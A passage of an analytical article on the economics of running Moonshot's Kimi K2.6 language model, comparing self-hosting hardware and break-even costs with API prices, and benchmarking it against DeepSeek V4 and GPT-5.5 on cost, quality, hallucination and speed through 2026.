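| 8 NVIDIA H200 | 1,128 GB | INT4 | Moonshot, NVIDIA, vLLM, SGLang |
| 4 NVIDIA B200 | 768 GB | NVFP4 | NVIDIA |
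| 4 NVIDIA B300 | 1,152 GB | NVFP4 | NVIDIA, vLLM |
| 8 NVIDIA B300 | 2,304 GB | INT4 or NVFP4 | SGLang |
| 4 AMD MI355X | 1,152 GB | INT4 | SGLang |
| 8 AMD MI355X | 2,304 GB | INT4 | vLLM |

Dell lists servers with the H200, B300, MI355X and AMD's older MI300X as compatible with Moonshot AI's model.

SGLang can't split the model across more than four AMD GPUs, because its attention software needs a multiple of 16 attention heads on each GPU and K2.6 has 64 in total. vLLM's instructions for AMD use eight GPUs, so the server may not start if an engineer copies the setting from one program to the other.

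NVFP4 is NVIDIA's four-bit format. Converting K2.6 to it rounds the weights a second time, but this did little harm in NVIDIA's measurements, which SGLang reproduces in its guide to the model. Scores rose on three of the six benchmarks, fell on two and stayed the same on one. The largest drop was half a point, on a test of graduate-level science questions.

The third program Moonshot recommends, KTransformers, is for people without that much GPU memory. It keeps most of the experts in ordinary memory and runs them on the server's CPUs. Moonshot reports that on a machine with eight NVIDIA L20s, which are much cheaper GPUs, KTransformers processed 640 input tokens per second and generated 24.5 output tokens per second, with 48 requests running at once. If 24.5 is the total for all requests, as it appears to be, the machine would generate about 2.1 million tokens a day, which Moonshot sells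 for about $8.50.

Smaller versions of the model are also available. Unsloth, a company that compresses open models, has cut Moonshot AI's weights to 340 GB by storing many of them in about two bits. This raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 1.84 to 2.41. Moonshot trained K2.6 to cope with four-bit rounding, not two-bit, so the compressed version is risky to use for an agent that has to get hundreds of steps right.

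### What SemiAnalysis measured

SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T*, part of the firm's InferenceX benchmark, estimates what it costs to process a million tokens on different machines. One set of results covers all three models because they share an architecture. The test uses four-bit weights and requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

| Machine | Output speed per user, tokens per second | Requests at once, roughly | Cost per million tokens |
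|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 38 | 736 | $0.04 |
| B200 | 67 | 178 | $0.13 |
| B200 | 95 | 9 | $0.29 |
| MI355X | 38 | 102 | $0.10 |
| MI355X | 67 | 17 | $0.17 |
| MI355X | 95 | 9 | $0.24 |
| GB200 | 64 | 1,203 | $0.06 |
| GB200 | 103 | 167 | $0.33 |
| GB200 | 141 | 27 | $0.70 |

SemiAnalysis has no H200 results at the speeds it compared, which is unfortunate because the H200 is the GPU in Moonshot's own example.

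Cost climbs steeply with speed because of batching. To write a token, a GPU has to read the relevant weights from its memory, and it can use the same read for every user in the batch. With fewer users, each step finishes sooner, but fewer tokens share the machine's hourly cost. On the B200, going from 38 to 95 tokens per second makes the model 2.5 times as fast for each user and about seven times as expensive. The cheapest chip also changes, from the B200 at the two lower speeds to the MI355X at 95.

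These are the costs of owning the hardware at the scale of the largest cloud companies, which SemiAnalysis puts at $1.73 an hour for a B200 and $1.50 for an MI355X. Almost nobody else can get GPUs that cheaply. The figures also average input and output. Eight out of nine tokens in the test are input, which is cheaper to process, so the 4 cents isn't comparable to Moonshot's $4.00 for output.

On the same mix, Moonshot's list prices give:

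- without caching: (8 × $0.95 + 1 × $4.00) ÷ 9 = $1.29 per million tokens
- with all input cached: (8 × $0.16 + 1 × $4.00) ÷ 9 = $0.59 per million tokens

The benchmark presumably processes each prompt from scratch, so $1.29 is the fairer comparison. A B200 at 67 tokens per second costs a tenth of that. Even the fastest GB200 setting costs only a little more than half of $1.29, though that is more than the fully cached price.

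Moonshot and the hosts use part of the difference to pay for idle machines, staff and networks, and Moonshot also has to recover the cost of training. Some of the measured costs may also be too low, because when a setup processes prompts on one group of chips and writes answers on another, SemiAnalysis divides by the chips in only one group.

### The break-even point for a rented server

Suppose a company rents eight B200s at $4 per GPU-hour. This assumed price is a little over twice the cost of owning the chips at hyperscale, and real quotes vary. The server costs $768 a day, whether or not anyone uses it. If maintaining it takes a quarter of a $200,000-a-year engineer's time, that adds $137 a day, for a total of $905.

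To find the break-even point, divide the daily cost by what the API would charge per million tokens.

| Type of work | API price per million tokens | Daily volume that matches $905 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out, no caching | $1.29 | 700 million |
| The same mix, all input cached | $0.59 | 1.5 billion |
| Coding agent, as in the 50-step session | $0.21 | 4.2 billion |

The server can handle the first of these volumes. If a B200 costs $1.73 an hour and processes tokens at 13 cents per million, it handles about 13 million tokens an hour. Eight of them could therefore process about 2.5 billion a day at 67 tokens per second per user. At that speed, the company would break even at 28% of capacity, or between six and seven hours of full load every day. At 95 tokens per second, it would break even at 62%.

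Few companies have such steady demand. If the server ran at full load for eight hours on each of 22 working days and sat idle otherwise, the server and the engineer would cost about $27,000 a month, while the same work would cost about $24,000 through the API. The company could run non-urgent work at night, but that would save less because Moonshot sells batch processing at 40% off.

A private copy is hardest to justify financially for coding agents. The company would need to run about 1,200 sessions of 50 steps every day, or ten for each of 120 developers, before the API bill matched the server's rent. The break-even point is this high because the API charges little for repeated text. A private server can also reuse that text to save work, but this doesn't lower the rent. The server could probably handle the load, since those sessions would write only about 30 million tokens a day.

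The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each extra dollar of hourly rent per GPU raises the first break-even point by about 150 million tokens a day. If a provider rents out four B200s, the smallest B200 setup NVIDIA lists, the point falls to about 400 million. Compared with the April prices of Parasail, a cheaper host, the same eight-GPU server would need about 1.1 billion tokens a day to break even, and hosts' prices have fallen since.

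Most companies that want K2.6 only because it is cheap should buy it by the token. Self-hosting makes financial sense for a company with a large, steady load and little repeated input, such as one that processes millions of different documents.

### Reasons to do it anyway

Some organizations have data that may not leave the building, such as medical records or classified files. They can run K2.6 on a server with no internet connection. A rented server is usually in someone else's data center, so these organizations have to buy the hardware, and the API's price hardly matters to them.

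Fine-tuning is another reason to run a private copy, and it doesn't necessarily take a large server. Moonshot AI describes a setup with two RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards and about 2 terabytes of ordinary memory. It uses LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. At the reported 44.55 tokens per second, one pass through a modest dataset of 10 million tokens would take about two and a half days, which is slow but workable.

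Moonshot is about to retire K2.6 from its API, and some hosts have already dropped it. A company that has spent months testing its product with K2.6 can run a private copy and keep exactly the same model for as long as it has the hardware. It can also decide how long to keep cached text. vLLM's guide includes a setup that stores this text in about 1.2 terabytes of ordinary memory, so the cache can last through a developer's lunch break.

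### What can go wrong

The example assumes a quarter of an engineer's time, which may be too little, especially at first. Discoverer's instructions have 14 parts, and one is a tuning run of 30 to 90 minutes that has to be repeated if the number of GPUs changes. The download alone takes two to four hours.

A server can also run without errors and still give worse results than Moonshot's API. SGLang's developers tested Moonshot's model on eight H200s and got 98.9% on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, but only 869 of 970 tool calls (89.6%) were valid. The mathematics result suggests that the weights were fine and the fault lay in the software around them. Moonshot's tool-call test is therefore worth running before using a private copy for agents.

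A company that runs one server needs a backup if its product has to stay online when a GPU fails. The backup can be a second server or an account with a host, but a second server nearly doubles the break-even volume.

Hardware chosen for K2.6 may not suit later Kimi models. K2.7 Code is an easy replacement, since Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.7 Code* page lists the same 595 GB size and deployment method. K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, which won't fit in the 1,128 GB of memory on an eight-H200 server. A company that rents can move to a larger machine when its contract ends, but one that bought H200s for K2.6 would need a second server to run K3.

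## Was K2.6 cheaper than DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 for the same quality?

In late April 2026, K2.6 cost slightly less to run than DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored slightly higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave better results than K2.6 at its highest setting but cost more than three times as much. At a lower setting that roughly matched K2.6's quality, GPT-5.5 probably cost about the same as K2.6. DeepSeek then cut its prices, and by late May V4 Pro cost less than a third as much as K2.6.

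These comparisons use the Intelligence Index, a composite score from Artificial Analysis. The April version, 4.0, combined ten tests on subjects such as science, programming and office work.

### Three ways to measure cost

**Price per token** is the figure on a price list. It doesn't show how many tokens a model needs for a job, and the amount of text in a token varies. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, it kept its list price but changed how the model splits text, which could raise the number of tokens by up to 35%. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) calls this an implicit price increase of the same size and argues that cost per task matters more than cost per token.

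**Cost to run the Index** is the total bill for putting a model through every test at its API prices. It includes the effect of lengthy reasoning, but it depends on the choice of tests, so bills from different versions of the Index aren't comparable. The April bills seem to leave out the discount on cached input, which Artificial Analysis only began to count in June, so they probably overstate the cost of long agent sessions.

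**Cost per task** is the average cost of one test item. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the measure in June, dividing the total cost by the number of tasks. It now averages the cost per task within each test and weights each average by that test's share of the score, so a few dozen long agent tasks can count for more than thousands of short questions. With either formula, the average may be far from the cost of a particular job.

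Cost per task also doesn't reflect how often a model succeeds. The cloud company DoiT suggests dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate. A model that costs $0.40 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time costs $1.00 per solved task. One that costs $0.60 and succeeds 75% of the time costs $0.80, so the model with the higher cost per attempt is cheaper per solved task. This assumes that someone notices the failures and that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt.

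### The April results

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, three days after K2.6. DeepSeek released V4 a day later in two sizes, the large V4 Pro and the much smaller V4 Flash. The DeepSeek results come from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026), and the GPT-5.5 and Gemini results come from its *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026).

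| Model | Score, Index version 4.0 | Cost to run the Index | Cost relative to K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 60 | about $3,300 | 3.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest setting | 57 | $4,811 | 5.1 times |
| GPT-5.5, medium setting | 57 | about $1,200 | 1.3 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | about $900 | 0.95 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | $948 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | $1,071 | 1.1 times |
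| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 | $113 | 0.12 times |
| GPT-5.5, low setting | not given | about $500 | 0.5 times |

The $3,300 figure for GPT-5.5 is an estimate. Artificial Analysis put GPT-5.5's bill 30% below Claude Opus 4.7's, which gives about $3,370. A later press comparison implies about $3,200.

The comparison at equal quality depends mostly on GPT-5.5's low setting, but its exact score is missing. Artificial Analysis said only that it came close to Claude Opus 4.7 with reasoning turned off. The newsletter writer Doroshenko ranks more than 1,000 models on a different combined rating, which gives GPT-5.5 low 1,938 points and K2.6 1,936. If the two were level, GPT-5.5 gave the same quality for about half the money. If GPT-5.5 low was somewhat worse, matching K2.6 would have taken a setting between low and medium, costing between $500 and $1,200, a range that includes K2.6's $948.

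V4 Flash was by far the cheapest of these models, at about an eighth of K2.6's bill. It scored seven points lower than K2.6, matching K2.5.

### How a 7.5-fold price gap became 3.5-fold

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI charged $5 per million tokens of new input and $30 per million tokens of output. The output price was 7.5 times the $4 Moonshot charged for K2.6, but the bill at the highest setting was only about 3.5 times as large.

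K2.6 generated many more tokens than GPT-5.5. It used about 160 million reasoning tokens on the Index, according to Artificial Analysis. A chart in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) shows GPT-5.5's output as 75 million tokens.

- K2.6: 160 million × $4 per million = $640
- GPT-5.5: 75 million × $30 per million = $2,250

The second figure is 3.5 times the first, and the full bills differ by the same factor. At the medium setting, GPT-5.5 used even fewer tokens. Its bill was only 1.3 times K2.6's, and it scored three points higher.

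Reasoning therefore made up about two-thirds of K2.6's $948. The other $308 paid for the input and the answers. A customer who wanted to spend less on K2.6 had to make it reason less, and the only built-in way to do that was to turn reasoning off, whereas GPT-5.5 had five reasoning levels.

DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million new input tokens for V4 Pro and $3.48 per million output tokens, so V4 Pro's input was 83% more expensive than K2.6's and its output was 13% cheaper. V4 Pro generated 190 million output tokens, which cost $661. V4 Flash generated 240 million, but these cost only $67 because its output price was $0.28 per million.

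K2.6 cost about two and a half times as much to test as K2.5 and scored seven points higher. Artificial Analysis reports that K2.5 used 89 million tokens and cost $371. The price increase explains only part of the difference. At K2.6's prices, K2.5's tokens would have cost about $520, so the remaining $430 or so of K2.6's bill came from using more tokens. Anyone who moved from K2.5 to K2.6 and budgeted only for the higher prices could have spent more than planned.

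### The Pareto frontier

A chart of score against cost shows which models are worth considering. Suppose model A scores 50 and costs $100, B scores 55 and costs $300, and C scores 52 and costs $400. On these figures, B is a better choice than C because it scores higher and costs less. A and B are both reasonable choices, depending on how much the extra five points are worth. They form the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on score or cost without doing worse on the other.

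K2.6 scored higher than V4 Pro and cost less on the April bills. But K2.6 wasn't on the frontier either, because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57 and cost slightly less, at about $900. The cost difference is small and Gemini's figure is rounded, but Gemini also scored three points higher.

Yet Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (30 April 2026) placed K2.6 on the frontier, with V4 Pro just below it. The two results don't conflict, because that chart plotted the score against price per token. China AI Map's *Model matchup* lists Gemini at $4.50 per million tokens, which fits the 3:1 mix of input and output tokens that gives K2.6's price of $1.71. Gemini cost more than twice as much per token, but it must have used far fewer tokens.

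For a buyer, the total bill is a better guide than the price per token. The firm's statement that the leading open models cost between half and one-sixth as much as their closed rivals also refers to price per token. K2.6 was no cheaper than Gemini on the total bill.

The bill is based on Moonshot's own prices. Parasail sold K2.6 for about a third less in April, and the same tokens would have cost roughly $650 there. That would have put K2.6 back on the frontier, provided that Parasail ran the model as well as Moonshot did and GPT-5.5's low setting scored below 54 points. Other companies can also host V4, because its weights are open, but customers can't shop around in the same way for GPT-5.5.

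### DeepSeek's price cut

In late May, DeepSeek made its temporary 75% discount on V4 Pro permanent, according to Chow's *DeepSeek V4 Pro tops global bang-for-buck ranking after 75% price cut* in the South China Morning Post. The discount lowered the price of output to $0.87 per million tokens and the cost of running the Index on V4 Pro from $1,071 to $268. K2.6 then cost 3.5 times as much as V4 Pro to run on the Index and scored two points higher.

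The $268 is exactly a quarter of the old bill, but the savings are larger for coding agents because DeepSeek had cut the price of cached input by much more, from $0.145 to $0.0036 per million tokens. Repeated text, which made up most of the cost of the earlier 50-step coding session, became almost free with V4 Pro.

| Model | Cached input | New input | Output | 50-step session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
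| K2.6 | $0.16 | $0.95 | $4.00 | $0.75 |
| V4 Pro, April | $0.145 | $1.74 | $3.48 | $0.78 |
| V4 Pro, late May | $0.0036 | about $0.44 | $0.87 | $0.09 |
| V4 Pro, from mid-August, peak hours | $0.044 | $1.32 | $3.96 | $0.40 |
| V4 Pro, from mid-August, other hours | $0.022 | $0.66 | $1.98 | $0.20 |
| V4 Flash, April | $0.028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.12 |

The late-May price of new input is a quarter of the April price, assuming the 75% cut also applied to it. The session costs are again calculated assuming equal token use.

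In June, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.0 of the Index with version 4.1. On the new version, V4 Pro also passed K2.6 on quality, scoring 44 to K2.6's 43, and cost 4 cents per task. GPT-5.5 scored 55 at its highest setting and cost 99 cents per task.

The new scoring gave more weight to agent tasks; K2.6 itself hadn't become worse. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs* traces the model's April lead to three tests of other skills: graduate-level science questions, the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and scientific programming. Those three made up 26% of the new score, while tests of office work, command-line work and banking support made up half. V4 Pro had already done better than K2.6 at office work in April, with 1,554 points against 1,484 on GDPval-AA, which ranks models by comparing the documents and analyses they produce. Under the usual formula for such ratings,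 a judge would prefer V4 Pro's work about 60% of the time.

### Three cents for what?

On 31 July DeepSeek released an updated V4 Flash that was better than K2.6 and much cheaper. It scored 50 on the Index, six points more than V4 Pro, and cost about 3 cents per task. Willison (2026) published a chart from Artificial Analysis the same day, with a description that puts K2.6 among the models that cost ten times more, which implies roughly 28 cents per task.

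The 3 cents is an average cost per task, but some reports misread it. The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* gave it as the cost of the full set of tests. V4 Flash used 240 million output tokens on the full set in April, and 3 cents buys only about 107,000 at DeepSeek's price of $0.28 per million. The article's other figures, such as 86 cents for Kimi K3 and $3.15 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, are also averages per task.

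OpenAI had cut its prices a day before DeepSeek's release. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its smaller models, by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At its highest reasoning setting, Luna scored 51 and cost 5 cents per task. Customers could now get a closed OpenAI model that was better than K2.6 for less than a fifth of the cost. In April, K2.6's lower price had been one of the main reasons to choose it over OpenAI's models.

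V4 Flash cost 3 cents per task for only about two weeks. In mid-August DeepSeek released an updated V4 Pro and raised the prices of all its models. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed* gives the new cost per task as 11 cents for V4 Flash and 25 cents for V4 Pro, both more than Luna. If K2.6's cost hadn't changed, it was now about two and a half times V4 Flash's, down from ten times.

The "permanent" discount on V4 Pro lasted less than three months. DeepSeek now charges double at peak times (01:00–04:00 and 06:00–10:00 UTC), which cover most of the working day in Beijing. V4 Pro's output then costs more than it did in April. American companies can do most of their daytime work at the lower rate, but European companies pay the peak rate for part of the morning. Even at peak prices, a 50-step session would cost about half as much on V4 Pro as on K2.6.

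### Where K2.6 stands now

K2.6 has no score on the current version of the Index, 5.0.1, and its cost per task is blank on Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* page. K3.1 Pro scores 46 and costs $3.68 per task.

K2.6's last overall score seems to be 27, on version 4.3, which Artificial Analysis used for a few weeks in the autumn. The host Doubleword and LLMBase's *K2.6 (Reasoning)* both list that score.

| Index version | K2.6 | V4 Pro | V4 Flash | Kimi K3 |
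|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, April | 54 | 52 | 47 | not yet released |
| 4.1, June and July | 43 | 44 | 40 | 57 |
| 4.3, autumn | 27 | 36 (August update) | 39 (V4.1 Flash) | 44 |

K2.6's weights did not change, so its score fell from 54 to 27 entirely because the tests became harder and counted in different proportions. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the graduate-level science questions, one of K2.6's strongest subjects, in September because the best models had nearly mastered them. Version 4.3 then added a harder test of command-line work and a new test in which models carry out tasks across several business programs.

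K2.6 was two points ahead of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April but nine points behind the updated version in the autumn. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was 12 points ahead of K2.6 and cost 27 cents per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) vs. Kimi K3 (Max)*. Kimi K3 was five points ahead of V4.1 Flash but cost $2.00 per task.

K2.6 can be compared directly with GPT-5.5 on AA-Briefcase, a part of the current Index that tests models on pieces of realistic business projects. The projects would take people weeks and include thousands of files. GPT-5.5's medium setting is fixed at 1,000 points and K2.6 has 820, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6 (Reasoning) vs. Claude Opus 4.7 (Max)*. By the usual Elo formula, K2.6 would win about one comparison in four. GPT-5.5 medium led by only three points on the April Index, which suggests that the April tests understated its lead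 on long office projects.

### Wrong answers

On the Index's test of factual questions, K2.6 was much less likely than V4 Pro or GPT-5.5 to give a wrong answer when it didn't know the right one, which can matter more than a few points on the overall score. The test's hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, out of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In April the rate was 39% for K2.6, 94% for V4 Pro and 86% for GPT-5.5 at its highest setting.

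GPT-5.5's 86% rate applies only to the 43% of questions it didn't answer correctly. It got the other 57% right, more than any other model. K2.6 got 33% right, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). V4 Pro's overall score was −10. The published results for the other two models fit a score equal to the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and by that formula V4 Pro got about 43% right.

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
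|---|---|---|---|
| K2.6 | 33 | 26 | 41 |
| V4 Pro | about 43 | about 53 | about 3 |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 57 | 37 | 6 |

(The V4 Pro row doesn't add up to 100 because of rounding.)

K2.6 gave the fewest correct answers but also the fewest wrong ones. V4 Pro gave twice as many wrong answers. That difference could easily justify K2.6's higher price for a program that answers customers' questions with nobody checking. It matters less for a coding agent, which can often find its own mistakes by running its code.

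### Coding

GPT-5.5's six-point lead over K2.6 in April was an average across tests, some nearly tied and others far apart. *AI Model Comparison*, a page that republishes the individual results, lists nearly equal scores for following instructions (75.9% for GPT-5.5 and 76.0% for K2.6). K2.6 scored slightly higher on simulated customer service for a telephone company. But on Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of programming and command-line work, GPT-5.5 scored 60.6% and K2.6 scored 43.9%.

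GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.4 times as often as K2.6, so if the 3.5-fold cost difference also held on this test, a solved task would cost about 2.5 times as much with GPT-5.5 under DoiT's formula. However, an hour of a programmer's time spent sorting out K2.6's failed attempts would cancel the savings on a great many tasks.

K2.6 ranked sixth of 67 in late April, close behind two Claude models, on a leaderboard where developers compare web pages made by two anonymous models. Kan and colleagues think such evidence from actual use deserves more attention than benchmarks, partly because AI companies train their models to do well on the best-known tests. They also cite a study that found 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam contradicted published research. K2.6's two-point lead over V4 Pro is based partly on that test and is small enough for such flaws to matter.

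Kan and colleagues' engineers mostly switched between GPT-5.5 and Claude. They expected V4 to be the cheapest alternative to closed models but didn't expect it to replace those models in their work. Kan and colleagues didn't report a similar trial of K2.6.

### Speed

The Index score and the cost don't include waiting time. LLMBase's *Model Comparison* measured K2.6 at 37 tokens per second and GPT-5.5 at 55. Since K2.6 also wrote about twice as many tokens on the Index, it would have taken about three times as long as GPT-5.5 to write them. In November, K2.6 took 111 seconds on average to begin answering a test question on Moonshot's API, because it reasons first. The updated V4 Pro took 23 seconds in the autumn, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max)とKimi K3 (Max)*.

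The delay hardly matters for a job that runs overnight, but it matters a good deal to a programmer waiting for each answer. Some of Kan and colleagues' engineers were willing to pay six times the price for 2.5 times the speed. K2.6 users could get faster output from some outside hosts at Moonshot's price.

### Cost per coding session

No independent tester appears to have published what K2.6, V4 and GPT-5.5 cost per finished coding task. The closest thing is usage data from OpenCode, a coding agent that works with many models. OpenCode's *Compare AI models* covers the two months to late May, when users completed 1.45 million sessions with K2.6 and 1.89 million with V4 Pro.

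K2.6 used 5.1 trillion tokens in those sessions, or about 3.5 million per session. V4 Pro used 10 trillion, or about 5.3 million per session. If both models had the mix of cached input, new input and output that *TokTier* found in real coding sessions, the average session would have cost about 72 cents with K2.6. With V4 Pro, it would have cost about $1.18 at April's list prices and 13 cents after the discount.

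OpenCode counts a session as completed whether or not the code worked, so these aren't costs per solved problem. Users may also have given V4 Pro bigger jobs, since it accepts about four times as much text at once. But the difference in token use is large, and V4 Pro also wrote more than K2.6 in the April Index. At list prices, K2.6 was probably cheaper than V4 Pro for coding. With DeepSeek's discount, V4 Pro was cheaper, because the discount far outweighed K2.6's lower token use.
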